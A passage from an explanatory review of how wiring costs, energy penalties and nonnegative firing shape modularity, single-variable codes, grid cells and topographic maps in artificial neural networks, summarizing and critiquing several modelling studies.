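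Sheeran and colleagues provide evidence that geometry accounts for much of the effect. They measured the Shannon entropy of the weights, which is high when a network spreads its total weight evenly over many connections and low when a few connections hold most of it. For example, four equal connections have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one holds 97% of the weight and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

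Both the spatial networks and those with a plain weight penalty became more modular during training, the spatial ones more so. Higher modularity went with lower entropy among the spatial networks, whereas modular networks in the other group had high entropy. A network can be modular in many ways, and the spatial penalty leaves only a narrow set of them, in which short connections hold most of the weight. The researchers suggest that space itself imposes this structure. When they tested the factors separately, networks with only the distance penalty had the lowest entropy of all.

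Sheeran and colleagues found the same pattern in networks whose units send spikes. They trained these networks on recordings of the digits zero to nine spoken in English and German. The networks had to choose among 20 answers, and those included in the study got more than 45% right, compared with 5% for guessing. Networks trained with the spatial penalty were again more modular and had lower entropy.

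The penalty on long connections also affected how activity could unfold over time. When units feed back into one another, the eigenvalues of their weight matrix roughly describe which patterns of activity grow, fade or oscillate. In the spatial networks, the largest eigenvalue was smaller and the rest varied more. The eigenvalues' imaginary parts, which correspond to oscillation, nearly vanished as the penalty increased. Sheeran and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of distance. Because A is as far from B as B is from A, the penalty treats both directions alike, so the weights in the two directions become more similar, and a perfectly symmetrical matrix has only real eigenvalues.

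*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports that the particular arrangement of a network's units affects what the network does. The study trained spatially embedded networks on a cognitive task and used them to predict brain activity in fMRI scans, which track changes in blood flow. Only the spatially embedded networks could predict the scans, and they needed the true arrangement of the brain's regions to do so. The general tendency of neighbouring units to behave alike was not enough to predict the scans.

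In these networks, geometry shaped the wiring early in training, and learning the task then partly undid its effect. The networks of Sheeran and colleagues show a hint of the same sequence. The correlation between a connection's length and its share of the weight weakened from −0.43 halfway through training to −0.28 by the end, apparently because some longer connections had become useful enough for the task to outweigh the penalty on their length.

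Real anatomy also creates problems for a network that a uniform box does not. *Cortically Embedded RNNs* (Sevenster, 2025) places units at the centres of cortical areas in the macaque and the human, and penalises connections according to their distance along the folded surface of the cortex. Sensory activity has to travel across the cortex to reach the frontal eye fields, which help direct the gaze. In the box, every unit receives the input directly, so no signal has to cross any distance.

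### When distance also means delay

Distance in a brain also affects timing, because a spike takes longer to reach a distant neuron. Barn owls locate sounds using circuits whose layout produces precisely tuned delays. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), Mészáros, Knight and colleagues built this effect into networks of spiking units and let training move the units. The delay between two units equalled the distance between them, so the network's timing could change only by moving the units.

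The networks learned the same spoken digits, mostly with 128 hidden units on a plane. Learning a separate delay for every connection would take 16,384 numbers, while the positions take only 256. Despite this restriction, the networks performed about as well as those with freely adjustable delays.

Even without any penalty, the networks with positions came to rely on short connections. Removing the longest 5% to 30% of their connections reduced accuracy less than it did in networks with free delays. The remaining connections were also more modular, whereas removing long-delay connections from the networks with free delays raised modularity (Q) only about as much as it would in a random network. Timing alone can therefore favour local wiring, and an emulation that reproduced the brain's delays would keep this bias even without a penalty on its connections.

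With a penalty proportional to distance, Q kept rising up to the strongest setting the researchers tried. Accuracy fell as the penalties grew, so the most modular networks tended to be the least accurate. Clustering, however, was higher in the networks with a plain weight penalty than in those with the distance penalty. Which network looks more like a brain can therefore depend on whether Q or clustering is used to compare them.

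The units in the earlier model by Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues could not move. Mészáros and colleagues argue that if they could, and distance were only penalised, they would probably all drift to the centre of the box, where every connection would be short and the penalty would no longer favour modules. Something has to keep the units apart. In a brain, neurons take up space and cannot overlap. In the model with delays, the units spread out because differences in timing are useful.

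The argument seems right, but the experiment does not test it. The researchers applied the penalty only to the weights, not the positions, so it did not pull the units together. A test of whether useful delays are enough to prevent a collapse would have to apply the penalty to the positions too.

### Groups of units with a shared function

People usually use "module" to mean a group of units that is wired together and has its own function. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) looked for both properties in a recurrent network of 400 units on a 20-by-20 grid. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks shared many steps, so a group of units that handled one step could serve several tasks.

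Even without a wiring cost, networks trained on such tasks form functional clusters, groups of units that are active in the same tasks, but the units in a cluster can be anywhere. Liu and colleagues added a penalty on weight size and another on weight size times distance, and let the program swap the positions of two units when that lowered the total penalty. Swapping helps because learning changes weights in small steps. A network that already performs well with long connections would have to get worse before it could move a function elsewhere, so training would tend to keep those connections.

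After training, about 100 of the 400 units accounted for nearly all of the network's performance, and units with similar functions sat close together. To test this clustering, the researchers counted isolated units (those with no unit from their own cluster among their eight neighbours), measured how far each cluster spread, and compared the results with 10,000 random shuffles of the important units' positions. Networks with the distance penalty had far fewer isolated units and more compact clusters than the shuffled versions, while networks with a plain weight penalty or no penalty did not differ from chance.

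The comparison networks had no distance penalty, so swapping the positions of two units didn't change how they worked, and nothing in training favored putting similar units together. The performance results are more informative. On the 20 tasks, networks with the distance penalty balanced accuracy and sparseness better than those with a plain weight penalty. The two were about equal on a harder set of 84 tasks, and on the 20 tasks when the units were placed along a line.

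In an experiment mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested what modules do by damaging the network instead of measuring its units' activity. They divided a trained network into the modules that gave the highest Q, removed one module at a time and measured how well the rest could still recognize each activity. In networks trained with the wiring cost, removing a module could almost destroy the ability to recognize some activities and leave others unaffected. For all three rewiring methods, the effects were more uneven than in networks trained without the cost.

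Some of that difference may come from the size of the modules. Networks trained without the penalty on long connections split into more modules, so each must have been smaller on average. Removing fewer units does less damage overall, so the effects are likely to be less uneven. Removing the same number of units from both kinds of network would make the comparison more convincing.

### Modular wiring without specialized function

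In these studies, modules emerged under a connection cost and were then tested for what they did. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, instead built the modules by hand, which let them set exactly how modular the wiring was. They point out that in earlier work, connection costs produced modular features only when combined with something else. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues used communicability for this, and Liu and colleagues used swapping.

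Their network had two modules of 25 recurrent units each. Every unit connected to all the others in its own module, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections joined the two modules in each direction. For this design,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so Q runs from 0, when the modules are fully connected, towards its maximum of 0.5 as they become separate.

Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules can therefore divide the task, each recognizing its own digit and sending the other a single bit that indicates whether that digit is odd or even.

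The researchers measured specialization in three ways:

- They froze the trained network and trained a small additional network to name each digit from the activity of one module. A specialized module reveals its own digit and little about the other.
- They trained a similar readout on both modules together, silenced one module and checked which digit became harder to name.
- They kept one digit the same, changed the other and measured how much a module's activity stayed the same.

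All three gave similar results. Even when Q was above 0.4, the modules were only weakly specialized, and specialization rose sharply only near the maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to a $p$ of one ninth, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. That is sparse by the usual standards, but far more than a module needs to send one bit. Each module could receive a good deal of information about the other's digit, and nothing in the task discouraged this. Accuracy increased with the number of connections between the modules.

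An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used larger modules of 100 units and partly different measures. On two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible connections in place. On the third, it rose gradually at first and became substantial from a Q of about 0.4.

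These thresholds do not transfer directly to brains, which have more modules and a different maximum Q. But moderately modular wiring was not enough to produce specialization, even though the design strongly favoured it with separate inputs and a task that splits in two. Similarly, a connection cost in the retina networks separated the left and right pixels more often than it produced a working detector for each side. Conversely, the functional clusters that Liu and colleagues describe can form in networks without modular wiring.

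What made modules specialize, then? Béna and Goodman identify several conditions:

| Condition | Effect on specialization |
|---|---|
| The two digits are often the same | Weakens or prevents it, because knowing one digit already reveals the other |
| The modules receive different kinds of input | Strengthens it, because skill at one gives less help with the other |
| Few connections between modules | Strengthens it, especially when each module sees only its own digit |
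| Few units in each module | Strengthens it, especially when both modules see both digits |
| Each module has its own output, and the more confident one decides | Weakens it, because one module often ends up making all the decisions and has to know both digits |

When both modules receive both digits, they divide the work only if each is too small to recognize both digits alone. Limiting the number of units and connections was the most reliable way to produce specialization, though how tight each limit had to be varied with the architecture.

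Physical constraints may produce specialized modules by making units and connections scarce, and modular wiring may be only one sign of that scarcity. If so, a network that received many more units could lose some of its specialization even if its wiring stayed modular, with a high Q. This remains a guess because Béna and Goodman used small networks, one family of tasks and one learning rule, and did not add units to networks that had already specialized.

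They also found that specialization can change within a fraction of a single trial. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. It continued to decline when the images were noisy, because it was then useful to keep exchanging information. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules began to process the first digit, and the module whose own digit arrived late switched to it afterwards. These changes happened faster when the modules had more connections between them.

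## How energy costs shape what each neuron represents

In Béna and Goodman's networks, modules specialized only when units and connections were very scarce. Penalizing activity can make individual neurons specialize, so that each responds to a single variable. Whether this happens depends on the data the network has to represent, and an example with two neurons shows why.

### Edge detectors and predictions

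Researchers have known since the 1990s that penalizing activity changes what neurons represent. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* (1996), Olshausen and Field described small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns. They minimized

$$E = \sum_x \Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

where $I(x)$ is the brightness of the patch at point $x$, $\phi_i$ is a pattern and $a_i$ is the activity of the unit that stands for it. The first part measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The function $S$ grows with the size of the activity, so the second part favours a sparse code. The learned patterns became short edges, each with its own position, orientation and width. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to features of the same kind.

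A cost on activity can also teach a network to predict. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed recurrent networks handwritten digits in a predictable order. The networks had no task. Training minimized only the average size of the units' total input,

$$L = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|u_i(t)|$$

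where $u_i(t)$ is the total input to unit $i$ at step $t$, for $N$ units and $T$ steps. The images fed straight into the units, so a network could lower this cost only by sending inhibition that cancelled each image as it arrived, which meant anticipating the image. Some units came to carry predictions and others carried whatever the predictions missed. Neuroscientists call this arrangement predictive coding. It emerged only because the network could not ignore the images. Otherwise the cheapest solution would have been silence.

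### Why a neuron should carry only one variable

Suppose two neurons have to represent an animal's position in a square box. Let $e_1$ be the west-to-east coordinate and $e_2$ the south-to-north coordinate, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and independent of the other. A firing rate cannot be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline rate high enough that its signal never takes it below zero. We measure energy use as the average squared firing rate, summed over the neurons.

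If each neuron handles one variable, the rates are $z_1 = 1 + e_1$ and $z_2 = 1 + e_2$. The average squared rate of a neuron is its squared baseline plus the variance of its signal, which is 1/3 here. The total is

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 2.67$$

Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that both neurons carry a mixture:

$$z_1 = b + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad z_2 = b + \frac{e_1 - e_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

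The variances stay the same, and other neurons can recover the position through connections of the same overall strength. But when the animal is in the southwest corner, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both −1 and the first neuron's signal falls to $-\sqrt 2$. The second neuron has the same problem in the northwest corner. The baseline $b$ must therefore rise to $\sqrt 2$, and the total becomes

$$2\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 4.67$$

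The mixed code uses 75% more energy to carry the same information.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, prove a general version of this result. Theorem 1 covers any number of independent variables, each with mean 0, variance $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. The firing rates are a linear function of the variables, $z = Me + b$, where $M_{jk}$ is the weight of variable $k$ in neuron $j$. The rates cannot be negative, and their variances must sum to a fixed amount $C$, which stops the network from saving energy by not firing. The codes that meet these constraints with the least energy are single-variable codes, in which each neuron depends on at most one variable.

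The proof follows the same steps as the example. Independent variables can all reach their extremes at once, so the baseline of neuron $j$ must be at least $a\sum_k |M_{jk}|$. Squaring that sum produces products of different weights, and the energy comes to

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2\sum_j\sum_{k\neq l}|M_{jk}||M_{jl}|$$

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only if no neuron gives weight to more than one variable. In the example, $C$ is 2/3, so the first term is 2.67, and the rotation adds 2.

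Theorem 1 leaves a gap, because a code can have the required variance while ignoring some of the variables. Theorem 2 closes it by requiring the network to reproduce its data. The network now receives only a mixture of the variables, $x = De$, and has to recover $x$ exactly from its firing rates through output weights $W$ and an offset, $x = Wz + b_x$. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The firing rates are a linear function of the underlying variables, as in Theorem 1.
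- No firing rate is negative.
- The columns of $D$ are at right angles and equally long, which is approximately true of a random mixture with many observations and few variables.
- The sum of the squared output weights is fixed.

Under these conditions, no neuron in a lowest-energy code represents more than one variable, and every variable has at least one neuron that represents it. The network separates the variables even though it never receives them separately.

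The published version of Theorem 2 omits the first assumption and allows any finite output weights. The current version corrects this after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. If any finite output weights are allowed, no code has the lowest energy, because a network can always halve its firing rates and double its output weights, which cuts the energy to a quarter and leaves the output unchanged.

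The theorem is false without the assumption of linearity, and Whittington and colleagues now give a counterexample. It encodes the two rotated signals, $u$ and $v$, with four neurons. One fires in proportion to $u$ when $u$ is positive and is otherwise silent, a second does the same for $-u$, and the other two do the same for $v$ and $-v$. None needs a baseline. This code uses 0.67 units of energy, half as much as the best linear code with the same output strength, and every neuron responds to both variables.

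Four neurons that split $e_1$ and $e_2$ in this way would also use 0.67, so the mixed and single-variable codes use the same amount here. The theorem thus applies to neurons that vary around a baseline, but not to neurons that are silent over part of their range, as many real ones are. The evidence for those neurons comes from simulations.

### Nonnegative firing matters more than sparseness

In the simplest simulation, Whittington and colleagues trained a linear network with 188 hidden units to turn one mixture of six independent variables into a different mixture. The loss included penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights. With all three penalties, each hidden unit carried information about a single variable. Removing any one penalty produced a code in which units mixed variables. The weight penalty keeps the network from shrinking its activity and compensating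 with larger weights, as the fixed output strength does in Theorem 2.

An emulation would keep the limit on negative firing, which is part of any realistic neuron model, but it might drop the other two costs. The ablations do not show what would happen then, because each ablated network learned without one of the constraints from the start, whereas an emulation would lose a constraint after its code had formed.

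Neither a penalty on the absolute size of activity, the usual way to make a code sparse, nor a sparsity penalty on the weights produced single-variable codes at any strength the researchers tried. The two-neuron example shows why the activity penalty failed. If activity can be negative, no baseline is needed, and the average absolute activity adds up to 1 for the single-variable code but 0.94 for the rotated one, so the penalty slightly favours mixing. If activity cannot be negative, the same penalty comes to 2 for the single-variable code and 2.83 for the rotated one, so it favours the single-variable code.

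Sparsity probably gave Olshausen and Field such specific edge detectors because most edges are absent from most patches. If only one of our two variables is nonzero at a time, rotating the code spreads each signal over both neurons and raises the total absolute activity by 41%. A sparsity penalty therefore favours one variable per neuron, even without a limit at zero. Whittington and colleagues also found this in a network trained on six categories, only one of which could be present at a time. Either their three constraints or a sparsity penalty gave each category its own neurons. They suggest that this could explain the human neurons that respond to one particular person or concept.

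Inoue and colleagues found further evidence that nonnegativity matters, using networks that classified clips of sound and video. Some had nonnegative activity and weights and learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. For a given amount of information about the correct answer, these networks retained less irrelevant information about their input than sparse networks trained by backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. Shallow backpropagation networks with a nonnegativity constraint did about as well as the Hebbian ones. However, this comparison measures how compact a code is, and a compact code need not have one variable per neuron.

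Whittington and colleagues also simulated nonlinear networks. When they cubed each input, so that a deep network had to undo a nonlinear distortion, neurons in the early layers encoded mixtures of variables and neurons in the later layers encoded single variables. The constraints also separated the variables in pictures of simple objects that varied in six ways, generally better than β-VAE, a standard method designed for the purpose.

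### When mixing saves energy

In the square box, the mixed neurons need a high baseline only because the animal visits the corners. Suppose it stays within the diamond $|e_1| + |e_2| \le 1$, and every point in the diamond is equally likely. Each variable still ranges from −1 to 1, but its variance is now 1/6, so a single-variable code uses $2(1 + 1/6) \approx 2.33$ units of energy. The rotated signals never fall below $-1/\sqrt2$, so their squared baseline is only 1/2 and the mixed code uses $2(1/2 + 1/6) \approx 1.33$ units, 43% less than the single-variable code.

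Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, work out when this happens. For two uncorrelated variables, replacing a mixed neuron with two single-variable ones saves energy unless

$$b_{\text{mixed}}^2 < b_1^2 + b_2^2$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the baselines of the two replacements. For a 45-degree neuron in our example, the right-hand side is 1. The baseline on the left is the distance from the centre of the data to their edge along the diagonal, which is 1.41 for the square and 0.71 for the diamond. One could slice all four corners off the square, and the single-variable code would remain better until the cuts came within a distance of 1 from the centre.

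The general theorem allows any number of variables and any correlations between them. Let $\bar s_j$ be variable $j$ minus its mean, with its sign chosen so that it extends at least as far above zero as below. The best linear code has one variable per neuron if every set of weights $w$ that combines two or more variables satisfies

$$\left(\min\, w\cdot \bar s\right)^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j w_k \langle \bar s_j \bar s_k\rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min \bar s_j\right)^2$$

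Here the minima and the averages, denoted by angle brackets, are over the data. If any such $w$ violates the inequality, at least some neurons in the best code are mixed. One consequence is that if every combination of extreme values occurs, each neuron should carry one variable, even if the variables are correlated.

This range condition also shows that whether a code counts as "mixed" depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. The diamond is a square turned by 45 degrees, and inside it the two rotated signals are independent and fill their whole range. An experimenter who had chosen those signals as the variables would say that each neuron in the lower-energy code represents one variable.

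To test the condition, Dorrell and colleagues computed the best linear codes for many datasets. The condition correctly predicted which codes would be mixed, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. In one case, removing a single data point from a corner switched the best code from single-variable to mixed.

They then trained nonlinear networks on a task like Bullinaria's "what" and "where" problem. Each image had one pixel on, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all 81 combinations occurred equally often, the hidden units kept the two answers separate. They next made the answers depend on each other in different ways. Removing corner combinations, such as the lowest value of both, produced strongly mixed codes, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers while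 leaving every combination possible produced less mixing than a corner cut that created the same statistical dependence. Networks that had to reproduce abstract variables or realistic images followed the same pattern.

In recurrent networks, the condition depends on timing. For example, if a network has to produce the waves $\cos t$ and $\cos 2t$, the second is at +1 whenever the first reaches −1, so they are never both at their minimum. Networks trained on pairs like this, where one frequency is a whole multiple of the other, mixed the two waves in the same neurons. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves eventually came close to every combination of values, and the networks used separate neurons for each wave.

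In the theory, one rare data point can determine how a brain represents the world, because the network must reproduce every point perfectly. Dorrell and colleagues also show that a network allowed to give up some accuracy to save energy ignores very improbable points. The range that matters for an animal is therefore probably the combinations it meets often enough to be worth representing well.

### Grid cells near rewards

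Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal is at any of several locations that form a hexagonal lattice. Two experiments published in 2019 produced conflicting results on how rewards affect these cells. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice but that the cells still represented only position. Boccara and colleagues found that the firing locations shifted toward the rewards, so the cells carried information about both position and reward.

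Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether position and reward were independent. In their model, objects either changed position from one environment to the next or stayed in the same places. When the objects moved, some units formed grids that the objects did not affect, and others responded to positions relative to an object, as object-vector cells do in rodents. When the objects stayed in the same places, the grids warped around them.

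Dorrell and colleagues point out that position and reward were not independent in either Butler's or Boccara's animal experiment. Butler's animals were much more likely to find rewards in some places than in others, but they also spent periods searching for randomly scattered rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. Boccara's animals had fixed reward sites for a whole day, which ruled out some combinations. The range condition therefore favours separate neurons for position and reward in Butler's experiment, and neurons that represent both in Boccara's.

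This difference also appeared in a linear recurrent network that tracked its own position and its displacement from a reward. The reward was placed randomly in some rooms and at one of two fixed sites in the rest. The network used separate neurons for position and reward until every room had fixed sites, when individual neurons came to represent both.

The theory explains both results with one rule, but Dorrell and colleagues knew the results beforehand, and their network was subject to the same energy penalties that the theory assumes. A stronger test would vary the share of random rewards in a single animal experiment. If the theory is right, even a modest share should keep the grids from warping.

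### Whether trained networks produce grid cells by themselves

These explanations assume that grid cells exist, but several groups have also tried to explain why they exist by training networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, trained recurrent networks to do this and to report position through simulated place cells, which stand in for hippocampal neurons that fire at particular locations.

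The hidden units' patterns depended on the shape of the target place cells' activity. When each target was a broad bump of activity around one location, the hidden units formed square grids. When an inhibitory ring surrounded the bump, the patterns became irregular. When the hidden units were also prevented from having negative activity, they formed hexagonal grids. Sorscher and colleagues explain this by breaking down the similarity between the targets into waves of different lengths. The inhibitory ring removes the long waves and leaves one preferred length. Nonnegative activity favours combining three waves of that length at 60 degrees to one another, which produces a hexagonal lattice.

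This result may depend on the modellers' choice of target as well as on navigation. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, targets and settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in a box 2.2 metres wide. Few developed anything like a grid cell, even though one unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count as a possible success. Networks that had to report coordinates, or bumps without an inhibitory ring, did not form grids.

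Grids appeared reliably only when the training target was the difference between two softmax functions (a softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1). Several earlier papers had described the target as a difference between two bell curves of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, no grids appeared. They then searched closely through the bell-curve settings for which the theory predicts grids. Only one of 1,086 networks did better than those trained on the softmax target, and two others with the same settings but different random starts did poorly.

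The grids also lacked important features of real ones. An animal has several groups of grid cells, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next. The networks usually formed only one group, whose spacing depended on the width the programmers had chosen for the targets. When the researchers gave the simulated place cells the varied sizes and multiple firing locations of real ones, the networks still tracked position accurately, but the grids disappeared.

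Sorscher and co-workers replied that their theory already accounted for the failures and that the grids survived changes in the width of the target. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answer that Sorscher and co-workers had varied the width only from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they varied it from 8 to 20 centimetres in networks of the same size, whether grids formed depended heavily on the width. They also found that nonnegative activity made both hexagonal and square lattices more common, with a larger effect on square ones. They point out that the theory describes the targets and not navigation, and that simple networks given no information about movement can also form grids if they are trained on the same targets.

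Sorscher and colleagues agree with their critics that the inhibitory ring is essential. They regard it as a plausible biological constraint, while the critics reply that real place cells do not have one. Present evidence favors the critics, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that real grid cells probably have a different origin. Path integration and nonnegative firing do not produce grid cells without further constraints.

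The dispute does not undermine the result that separate neurons represent position and objects. Whittington and colleagues obtained that result with a model that had no simulated place cells as targets. The model was trained to identify which of 256 squares it was in, and another term in the loss required each movement to change the code in a consistent way. The modellers chose that term, which builds a form of path integration into the code. But the separation of position from objects depended on nonnegativity, and it also appeared in networks that had nothing to do with space.

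Both critics and modellers expect nonnegative firing to be part of the eventual explanation of grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggest combining it with path integration, a code that can distinguish a very large number of positions, resistance to errors and an even spread of information across cells. According to Dorrell and colleagues, newer models that penalize energy and forbid negative firing do produce several groups of grid cells. In these models, the lattices of different groups have frequencies that are not whole multiples of each other, so under the range condition separate neurons should represent them.

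The dispute also shows that a statistical match with brain recordings can prove little. Networks trained on path integration contained few grid cells, yet they had predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal neurons almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity spanned more dimensions made better predictions. More varied activity gives a statistical model more signals to fit to the recordings, whether or not the network works as the brain does.

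### Why spatial networks can have mixed codes

Brain-like constraints seem to have had the opposite effect in the networks of Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues, where the full spatial cost made codes more mixed than a plain weight penalty did. This result is compatible with that of Whittington and colleagues, because neither the spatial cost nor the weight penalty was combined with a penalty on activity, and removing the activity penalty was enough to produce mixed codes in Whittington and colleagues' simulations.

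The task probably also contributed to the mixing. The correct answer was the option closer to the remembered goal, so it depended on the goal and the options together. A network cannot compute such an answer by adding up separate contributions from each variable, so some of its units have to respond to combinations. The deep networks with cubed inputs likewise had mixed codes in the layers that performed the nonlinear computation. Some combinations of goal and options presumably never occurred, since two equally close options would have no correct answer, and missing combinations can reduce the energy that mixed codes need.

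Whittington and Dorrell give an example in which minimizing energy use determines how a network solves a problem. The network has to sort four points into two classes. It can do this by combining two of its inputs, or by reading a third input that differs between the classes. If that difference is large, the network that uses the least energy has two neurons that read the third input. If it is small, reading it would require strong connections, so the network that uses the least energy has a separate neuron for each of the four points. Jarvis and colleagues, who devised the task, had explained this switch by how quickly a network learns each solution. Whittington and Dorrell show that minimizing energy use alone also produces it.

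Brains contain both kinds of code. In the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fruit fly's brain, neurons combine their inputs almost at random, which may help the cells they feed learn to respond to particular combinations. In the entorhinal cortex, some neurons respond to both position and velocity, which a circuit needs to update its estimate of where the animal is.

Other reports of mixed neurons may be mistaken. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron came to encode one object's position. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons that encoded the third would appear to respond to a mixture of those two.

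None of this explains why the spatial cost made codes more mixed than the plain weight penalty did, since both groups of networks had the same task and no penalty on activity. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish two effects of constraints. Nonnegative firing and an energy cost together influence how variables are divided among neurons, while wiring length influences where those neurons sit. If two neurons swap places and keep their connections, their firing uses the same energy, but the wiring length changes. So a brain could, in principle, have single-variable neurons and place similar ones side by side.

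In practice the two effects can interact. Penalties on the absolute size of weights, such as the one in the spatial networks, can favour some divisions of the variables over others even without a penalty on activity. Dorrell and colleagues say their theory does not yet cover influences such as sparse connections and anatomical constraints. The most direct test would be to add an activity penalty to the spatial networks and train them on variables that occur in every combination. If their codes remained mixed, the penalty on long connections would have to outweigh the energy saved by giving each neuron one variable.

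## How spatial constraints produce brain-like maps in vision and language models

In much of the cortex, neurons that respond to similar things sit near each other, forming topographic maps. Several research groups have tested whether artificial networks develop the same maps when their units have positions and training takes the distances between units into account.

### Two maps and the wire they save

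The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first stage of the ventral stream, a series of cortical areas that supports visual recognition. Neurons in V1 respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. This angle changes smoothly across the cortical surface, except at points called pinwheels, around which every angle appears in turn. A macaque has about three pinwheels per square millimetre of V1.

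Neurons farther along the stream respond to whole categories. In the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the human brain, neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other things cluster in patches. Other patches respond to places, limbs or written words. These patches depend on experience. *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) cites evidence that young macaques prevented from seeing faces do not develop face regions, and that people who never learn to read do not develop word regions.

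Such clusters can save wire. In a simple example, four neurons sit in a row, one step apart. Two respond to faces and two to places, and each has to exchange signals with the other neuron of its kind. In the order face, face, place, place, the two connections total 2 steps. In the order face, place, face, place, they total 4. But if each face neuron had to exchange signals with a place neuron instead, the alternating order would use less wire. Clustering saves wire only if neurons with similar responses need to communicate, either with one another or with the same targets.

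### A loss that makes neighbours respond alike

Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, turned that assumption into a training rule. They gave the units in one layer of an image-recognition network random positions on a flat sheet, and penalized the network when the similarity of two units' responses did not match a target for the distance between them. They took the targets from recordings of neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, which contains its face patches, and did not calculate wire length. The trained networks developed clusters of face-selective units much like one of the macaque's face patches.

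Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, extended the method to nearly every layer of a network and replaced the recorded curve with a more general rule. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\sum_k \big[1 - \operatorname{corr}(r_k, p_k)\big]$$

For each pair of units in a neighbourhood of layer $k$, $r_k$ contains the correlation between their responses across a batch of images, and $p_k$ contains their closeness, $1/(D+1)$, where $D$ is the distance between them. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the spatial part counts.

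Suppose the distances between three units are 1, 2 and 3, which gives closeness values of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the corresponding response correlations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, they rise linearly with closeness and the spatial loss is 0. Correlations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 also give a loss of 0. Reversing the first set, so that the most distant units are the most alike, gives a loss of about 1.93. The rule therefore requires similarity to fall with distance but does not fix how similar neighbours must be.

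An earlier version of the loss did fix this by penalizing the absolute difference between correlation and closeness. In a layer that represents a small area of cortex, all distances are short, so all closeness values are near 1 and this version forces nearly all the units to respond alike.

Margalit and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. It is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same filters at every location in the image, so changing the weights of one unit also changes those of many distant units. With arbitrary positions, smooth maps would be almost impossible to learn. The researchers therefore prepared the positions before the main training:

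1. They trained the network on its task alone.
2. They placed each layer's units on a sheet so that units with neighbouring views of the image sat near one another.
3. Within small neighbourhoods, they swapped pairs of units and undid any swap that made neighbours less alike in their responses to striped patterns.
4. They froze the positions and reset all the weights to random values.
5. They trained the network again on the task and the spatial loss together.

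*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* drops the requirement that filters be identical, and its networks also develop smooth maps while using little energy.

### The task matters as much as the spatial loss

For the task, Margalit and colleagues used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. It trains a network to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same photograph and different codes to different photographs. They compared it with the usual task of sorting photographs into 1,000 labelled categories. They also compared the two versions of the spatial loss, with $\alpha$ at 0.25 throughout:

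| Task and spatial loss | Smoothness of orientation map | Pinwheel density | Smoothness of face map | Category patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, relative | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Labelled categories, relative | 0.56 | 2.07 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Self-supervised, absolute | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Smoothness measures how much more alike neighbouring units are than distant ones. The orientation maps come from an early layer that corresponds to V1, and the face maps and patches come from a late layer that corresponds to the ventral temporal cortex.

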